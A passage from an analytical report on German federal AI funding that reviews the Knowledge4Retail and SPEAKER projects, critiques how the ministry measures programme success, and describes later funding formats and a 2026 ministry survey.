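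Whether that is fast enough depends on how many products a shop sells. For 10,000 products at a full hour each, a single computer would need almost 14 months. The work runs automatically, so a retailer could spread it over many computers, and the system needs to learn each product only once for all branches. But packaging changes often, and each new design may require another scan. Scanning takes additional time, for which Fraunhofer IPA gives no figure.

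The partners tried the models in several applications. In one, an employee scans a product with a small barcode scanner worn on a finger, and a movable spotlight shows where the product belongs on the shelves. This helps most with small products that look alike. Another was a refrigerator for canteens and break rooms that works without a cashier. Cameras and weight sensors register what a customer takes out, and the system adds it to a virtual shopping basket and bills the customer later. The system also alerts staff when the refrigerator needs restocking. Fraunhofer IPA developed the refrigerator in consultation with Livello, a company that was to contribute practical experience.

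Robots were meant to use the models and keep them up to date. A robot can plan its route through a shop if it knows where the shelves and goods are. According to DFKI, it then uses its sensors to compare the real shop with the digital one and update the model where they differ. This could keep layouts current without employees having to record every change. But any mistake the robot made, such as confusing two shampoos, would also enter the model and could spread to every program that used it.

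Accuracy therefore matters for the robot and even more for the refrigerator, where a mistake puts the wrong item on a customer's bill. Fraunhofer IPA describes the recognition as precise but publishes no error rate. It also says the spotlight saves time, but not how much. The hour per product is the only performance figure in its account of the results.

Knowledge4Retail ended in December 2022 and left an open-source platform on GitHub and a demonstration of a virtual shop. Any retailer or software firm can use the code to continue the work, but someone has to maintain it and connect it to each retailer's systems. An earlier research project, SeRoNet, had left code and a virtual marketplace for service robots, and a start-up went on to run the marketplace. Fraunhofer IPA mentions no such company for Knowledge4Retail. The drugstore chain dm was a partner, but it is unclear whether its branches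 use any of the results. Fraunhofer IPA gained expertise in 3D image processing that it can offer to other customers, including manufacturers whose robots pick goods out of boxes.

### SPEAKER: voice assistants for companies

Voice assistants for the home are often unsuitable for companies. Most store data in data centres outside European jurisdiction, which is a problem for patient records or trade secrets. SPEAKER was meant to give companies an alternative they could adapt to their needs while keeping control of the data. The Fraunhofer institutes IIS and IAIS led 17 other consortium members and more than 30 associated partners. The institutes presented the results in Berlin on 28 September 2023 (Fraunhofer IIS and Fraunhofer IAIS, *Grundlagen für eine europäische Sprachassistenztechnologie*, 2023).

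The platform consists of modules that companies can combine into an assistant. A keyword spotter detects the word that activates the assistant, and speaker recognition identifies who is talking. Automatic speech recognition turns the spoken request into text. The dialogue manager determines what the user wants and chooses a response, which the last module reads aloud. Companies can add technical vocabulary and connect their own databases.

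A company can improve or replace one module without rebuilding the others, but errors add up across modules. If speech recognition and the dialogue manager each handled 95 percent of requests correctly, and their errors were independent, only about 90 percent of requests would get through both without a mistake. Background noise and specialist terms, both common at work, make speech recognition harder.

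Several partners tried the technology in their own businesses. DATEV, which makes software for tax advisers, looked at customer questions, many of which are simple, according to the International Data Spaces Association. The start-up ONSEI worked on a "digital concierge" for hotel rooms. Its founder had found it too complicated to call the front desk or search a booklet for details such as the WiFi password. The hotels he approached were interested but demanded strict data protection, because guests treat a hotel room as a temporary home.

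*SPEAKER* (Ahmad, Bäuerle et al., 2024), the project's 194-page final report, confirms that partners tested the platform and its modules in various applications during the project. The abstract gives no figures. The two institutes' closing announcement describes the technology as robust against background noise but gives no measured error rate. Visitors to the closing event could assemble their own assistants from the modules. This shows that the modules worked together, but a demonstration is much easier than daily use in a workshop or hospital.

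The project ran from April 2020 to September 2023, half a year longer than the three years the ministry had planned for the implementation phase. It is unclear whether any company has bought a licence since then. Licensing would have been an obvious route, because the final report lists attractive licence models among the platform's requirements and Fraunhofer had licensing experience. *SPEAKER*, the project leader's presentation (Fischer, 2021), cites Fraunhofer IIS's worldwide licensing of audio technologies such as mp3.

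The most visible successor is OpenGPT-X, a project to develop large language models for Europe. Fraunhofer IIS and IAIS also led this project, with funding from the same ministry. In an interview published by Fraunhofer IIS, Bernhard Grill describes OpenGPT-X as building on SPEAKER. OpenGPT-X produced Teuken-7B, a model with seven billion parameters (values adjusted during training). The partners trained it in the 24 official languages of the EU and released it as open source for research and commercial use, according to idw's *Multilingual und Open Source*.

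Grill presented the two projects as stages of the same work while SPEAKER was still under way. By the time SPEAKER ended, Fraunhofer IAIS was already using language models in the dialogue systems it developed in Dresden. This suggests that the two Fraunhofer institutes' own work was moving towards language models, but it does not show that customers rejected SPEAKER because of them, and neither institute reports that large language models overtook it. A text model such as Teuken-7B could do much of the dialogue manager's job, but an assistant would still need other software to recognise speech and read out the answers, so some of SPEAKER's modules could remain useful.

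## How success was measured and how later funding changed

Few of the 16 projects published sales, savings or user numbers. The ministry may know more, because German budget law requires it to check whether its funding programmes work (Erfolgskontrolle, or "success control"). BMWK's 2022 notice requires grant recipients to supply data for this check during and after their projects. The rules of the 2019 call may have differed in detail.

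### Who checks the projects

The ministry keeps these data confidential and publishes them only in a form that identifies no person, company or organisation. A company can therefore admit more easily that a product failed, but outsiders cannot tell from the published results which projects succeeded. The ministry also could not break the results down by field without identifying the only quantum computing project in the first call.

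Recipients of the money are easier to identify, because EU rules require governments to publish every individual aid award above 500,000 euros. The Federal Court of Audit (Bundesrechnungshof) also has the right to inspect the grants.

Under the 2022 notice, the ministry commissions accompanying research teams to follow international trends, advise projects on business models, connect them with one another, and study the problems they share. The teams also compare the projects' innovations, analyse what a whole call contributed to digitalisation, and take part in the success control. These tasks can conflict, because a team that has helped a consortium with its business model may later have to judge whether the model worked, and because it also helps to publicise the programme.

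The project management agency is in a similar position. According to DLR Projektträger's *The digital future of the economy*, the agency played a major role in shaping the competition, handles applications and grants, and carries out the programme evaluation. It knows the projects better than an outsider could, but a poor result would reflect on its own work. An external evaluator would be more independent, but the 2022 notice mentions one only as a possibility.

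An evaluation of the whole competition would also have to cover the 2020 calls. While the ministry was still called the BMWi, the agency counted 24 consortia, eight more than the first call had funded.

In its July 2022 notice, BMWK calls the funding framework that ran from 2019 to 2022 extremely successful for everyone involved, because it made funding faster, more flexible and much more transparent. The ministry gives no figures to support this. All three points concern the administration of grants and don't show whether anyone used the funded platforms. KEEN, SPEAKER and Service-Meister were still running when the notice appeared, so it was too early to judge their economic effect.

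### What the indicators count

The notice lists indicators for measuring success but sets no target values, such as the share of the money that should go to SMEs. The table shows the most important indicators, starting with those furthest from an economic effect.

| Indicator | What it captures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SME share of funding, participation of start-ups | Who took part | What they gained |
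| Projects completed according to their milestones | Whether consortia kept to the plan | Whether the plan was a good one |
| Publications, media coverage, newsletters and flyers | Visibility | Whether readers did anything with the results |
| Prototypes, demonstrators and pilot applications | Technical feasibility | Use after the grant ends |
| Patents and patent applications | Inventions | Income from them |
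| New products, services, platforms and business models | Steps towards a market | Sales |
| New businesses | Economic activity | Survival, and whether the founders needed the grant |
| Follow-up projects and investments | Continued interest | Who pays |

The first five rows mainly measure activity and technical output, so a consortium could do well on all of them without winning any customers. Follow-up investment is better evidence of economic value, at least when private investors risk their own money. But the ministry groups it with follow-up projects, which may depend on further grants. OpenGPT-X would count as a success for SPEAKER on this measure, although the same ministry funded both.

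Sales and user numbers have no separate indicator. The Service-Meister ticket system that replaced spreadsheets at the manufacturer ESW would therefore probably count as a pilot application, and so would a pilot that a company switched off on the last day of funding. No indicator compares results with their cost either.

Some of the remaining indicators, such as the employment rate and the share of highly qualified workers in the local workforce, are too broad because a grant of 10 million euros could not change them noticeably. Greenhouse gas emissions are more useful in some cases. For example, a chemical company can measure a plant's emissions before and after it installs a new control system.

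### What rejected applicants could show

Even good sales figures would not show how much the grants achieved, because some companies would have developed their products without funding. Comparing the winners with rejected applicants could help, and the best comparison group is the 19 consortia that passed the first selection round in 2019 but did not win.

If an evaluator found that 60 percent of the winning consortia had brought an AI product to market after five years, compared with 45 percent of the 19 others, the grants would explain roughly 15 percentage points of the winners' success. The other 45 points would probably have happened without the grants. The 15-point estimate could be too high, since the reviewers picked the consortia they thought strongest. The evaluator could reduce this problem by comparing only narrow winners with narrow losers, but that would leave very few consortia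 to compare.

Small numbers are a problem even with all 35. The standard error, which measures how much the gap could vary by chance, would be:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 16 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 19) ≈ 0.17

The standard error is 17 percentage points, so the 95 percent margin of error would be about 33 points in either direction. A gap of 15 points could easily be due to chance. An evaluator could get a larger sample by counting companies instead of consortia, but partners in the same project tend to succeed or fail together, so this would improve precision less than adding independent companies would.

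The comparison could also make the programme look worse than it was. The ministry wanted the platforms to benefit whole industries, including companies whose applications had failed. If a rejected applicant built a successful product with Knowledge4Retail's open-source code, the gap between the two groups would shrink even though the programme had worked as intended. Some of the 19 may also have found other public funding. An evaluator would have to ask the losing consortia whether they had used the platforms or received other public funding, and separately count how many outside companies use the platforms.

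### Smaller steps before large grants

The 2022 programme kept the large ecosystem projects but added cheaper ways to prepare or replace them. BMWK set up four formats, although individual calls could depart from some of the formats' limits.

| Format | Grant per project | Funded partners | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation concepts | usually under €1 million | 2–3 | 6–12 months |
| Application and technology projects | €1–10 million | 3–7 | up to 36 months |
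| Ecosystems | €10–15 million | 8–15 | usually 36 months |
| International cooperation | set in each call | 3–5 in Germany | up to 36 months |

Innovation concepts cover work like that of the 35 consortia in the 2019 competition phase. Partners study feasibility, agree on requirements with future users or build a network. The ministry can then support the most promising concepts further. The ministry hoped to attract young and small companies in particular. Ten concepts at the usual ceiling of 1 million euros cost as much as one average project from the first call, so the ministry can drop weak ideas before spending much on them.

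Two early grants were well below the ceiling. According to the Deutscher Bundestag, the research organisation Fraunhofer received about 248,000 euros in 2024 for seven months' work on WebMarQC, a quantum computing concept. acatech, Germany's academy of science and engineering, received about 212,000 euros for five months' work on DigiEnabler, a green technology concept.

A concept can show that an idea is technically sound and that companies are interested. It is much weaker evidence that they will later share data or pay for a service, and a platform may fail if they don't. The technology may also change before the main project begins if partners spend a year on a concept and then have to apply again.

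The notice allows ecosystem projects to run in several phases, with milestones at which a project can end early, so the ministry no longer has to commit to three full years. The partners must also develop a strategy for rapid growth.

The ministry now prefers a company to lead the consortium where possible. This would have changed the first call considerably, because universities, research institutes or an industry association led at least five of the 16 projects. A company that plans to sell the platform has a stronger reason to keep working on it after the grant ends, but it may also steer the platform towards its own products, which could put off competitors. A university or an association is more neutral, but it often has no business that could run the platform.

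### Generative AI for SMEs

The economics ministry reused the competition's name for the 2024 call "Generative KI für den Mittelstand" (generative AI for SMEs). By then, companies could buy access to powerful generative models, which produce text, images or other content. The new programme concentrates on making this existing technology useful to smaller companies, rather than funding platforms for whole industries.

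*GenKI4Media*, DFKI's description of one of the funded projects, explains why SMEs might need help. General models lack sufficient knowledge of a company's specialised field and make more mistakes there than on general topics. Users also find it hard to follow how a model arrived at its output, so they trust it less.

GenKI4Media develops AI assistants for media, culture and the creative industries. It began in February 2025 and is due to run for 36 months, according to DW Innovation's *GenKI4Media*. The seven partners are DW Innovation, which is part of the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, the news agency dpa, the research institutes DFKI and Fraunhofer FOKUS, and the technology companies 3pc, ART+COM and Condat. Condat coordinates the project. GenKI4Media looks like one of the 2022 programme's application and technology projects because it has seven partners, runs for three years and is led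 by a company. Its consortium is less than half the size of the average one from 2019.

DW Innovation is helping to manage three pilots:

- software that turns photos, videos and text into 3D models of real places, for example for investigative reporting
- a language model that flags passages in several languages that may breach media law or press codes
- ready-made web pages with agency news, which smaller media organisations could buy and adapt

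The second pilot would be fairly easy to assess. Editors could check a sample of articles themselves, then count how many real breaches the model had found and how many of its warnings were false. Both figures are needed because a model that flagged every article would find every breach but be useless. The partners first need good training data in several languages, which DW Innovation describes as a main challenge. DW Innovation is also the project's evaluator, so it will assess pilots that it helps to run.

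The web pages offer a more direct test of the market because their sales can be counted, but it is too early for sales figures. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that the partners presented initial results to about 40 people from research and industry at a workshop in Berlin in April 2026. The project runs until the end of January 2028.

The project connects its assistants to companies' existing IT through standard interfaces and open-source technology, which could make it easier to change suppliers later. DLR Projektträger's *Wirkungsvolle Förderung für den Mittelstand* (2026) lists dependence on technology providers among the problems SMEs now have to consider, along with IT security and control over their data.

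Responsibility for the programme has moved from the economics ministry to the Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space (BMFTR). The economics ministry had put the programme's accompanying research out to tender, according to Stotles' *Wissenschaftliche Begleitung, Vernetzung, Ergebnistransfer und Programmkoordinierung (Begleitforschung)*, but DW Innovation names the BMFTR as the funder of GenKI4Media. The BMFTR also commissioned a study for the programme from the Einstein Center Digital Future in Berlin, *Generative AI in Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2026).

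The study covers EU support for companies that want to use AI. The Digital Europe programme gives SMEs access to advice, test facilities and computing centres, while Horizon Europe funds innovation projects and brings companies together with researchers. The study recommends that companies start early. It may help participants find their next grant, but it does not assess what the German projects have achieved.

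### A survey on why results don't reach the market

Another ministry, the Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation (BMDS), is preparing a funding programme to help SMEs and start-ups bring digital technologies to market. It asked for opinions in an online survey from 2 to 23 March 2026, which it advertised on its own channels and sent to associations and networks. BMDS's *Auswertung der Stakeholder-Umfrage zur Förderung digitaler Schlüsseltechnologien* (2026) evaluates 1,170 responses.

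The ministry concludes that Germany's main difficulty is turning research results into products and viable business models, a stage often called the "valley of death", and that the country does not necessarily lack research or technical skill. When asked what makes this stage difficult, 74 percent of respondents named a lack of finance, 61 percent bureaucracy and 45 percent uncertainty about regulation. Only 11 percent named weak demand.

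These answers should be treated with some caution. Six in ten respondents took part because they or their organisations were interested in a grant, so their wish for more money and less paperwork is unsurprising. The wording of the question also implied that there were obstacles. Developers may be reluctant to blame their own products, and a survey of potential customers could give a very different picture of demand. Only 23 percent of the respondents came from SMEs or start-ups, the programme's main target group.

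The ministry's conclusion is also somewhat stronger than the answers support. When choosing goals for the new programme, 62 percent of respondents picked further development of key technologies, 58 percent picked market entry, and 58 percent picked knowledge transfer. Most respondents apparently want support for both development and marketing.

Their views on how to measure success differ clearly from the practice of the 2022 programme.

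| Measure of success | Respondents in favour | Separate indicator in the 2022 notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Market launch and sales | 57% | No |
| Reach and number of users | 54% | No |
| New products or services | 42% | Yes |
| Trust in AI and other key technologies | 40% | No |
| Contributions to standards | 28% | Yes |
| New partnerships | 25% | Yes, as networks |
| New companies | 23% | Yes |

The 2022 notice leaves out the two most popular measures and includes the three least popular. A practical reason is that a ministry can count partnerships and contributions to standards when a project ends, but sales may take years to develop and companies may want to keep them secret.

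Respondents also preferred smaller grants. Forty-three percent chose 5 million euros as the maximum for a whole project and 27 percent chose 2 million, so 70 percent favoured a limit no higher than half the average grant in the first call. Only 12 percent supported 15 million, the top of the range for ecosystem projects. In written comments, most respondents who mentioned large consortia criticised the effort of coordinating them. Others warned that results would go unused without follow-up funding, or that slow approval could leave an AI project out of date before it began.

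BMDS did not ask about the KI-Innovationswettbewerb in its survey, so the results cannot show how many of the competition's projects failed to reach the market or whether smaller consortia would have done better. The survey records what people with an interest in research funding think of the system in general.

By mid-2026 the digital ministry was looking for an outside agency to run a planned programme with the working title TECH-TO-PRODUCT, according to TED's *Vergabe einer Projektträgerschaft zum geplanten Förderprogramm TECH-TO-PRODUCT* (2026), a tender notice in the EU's procurement journal. The name and timing suggest that this is the programme the ministry's survey was for. The agency would handle day-to-day management, much as DLR Projektträger did for the competition.
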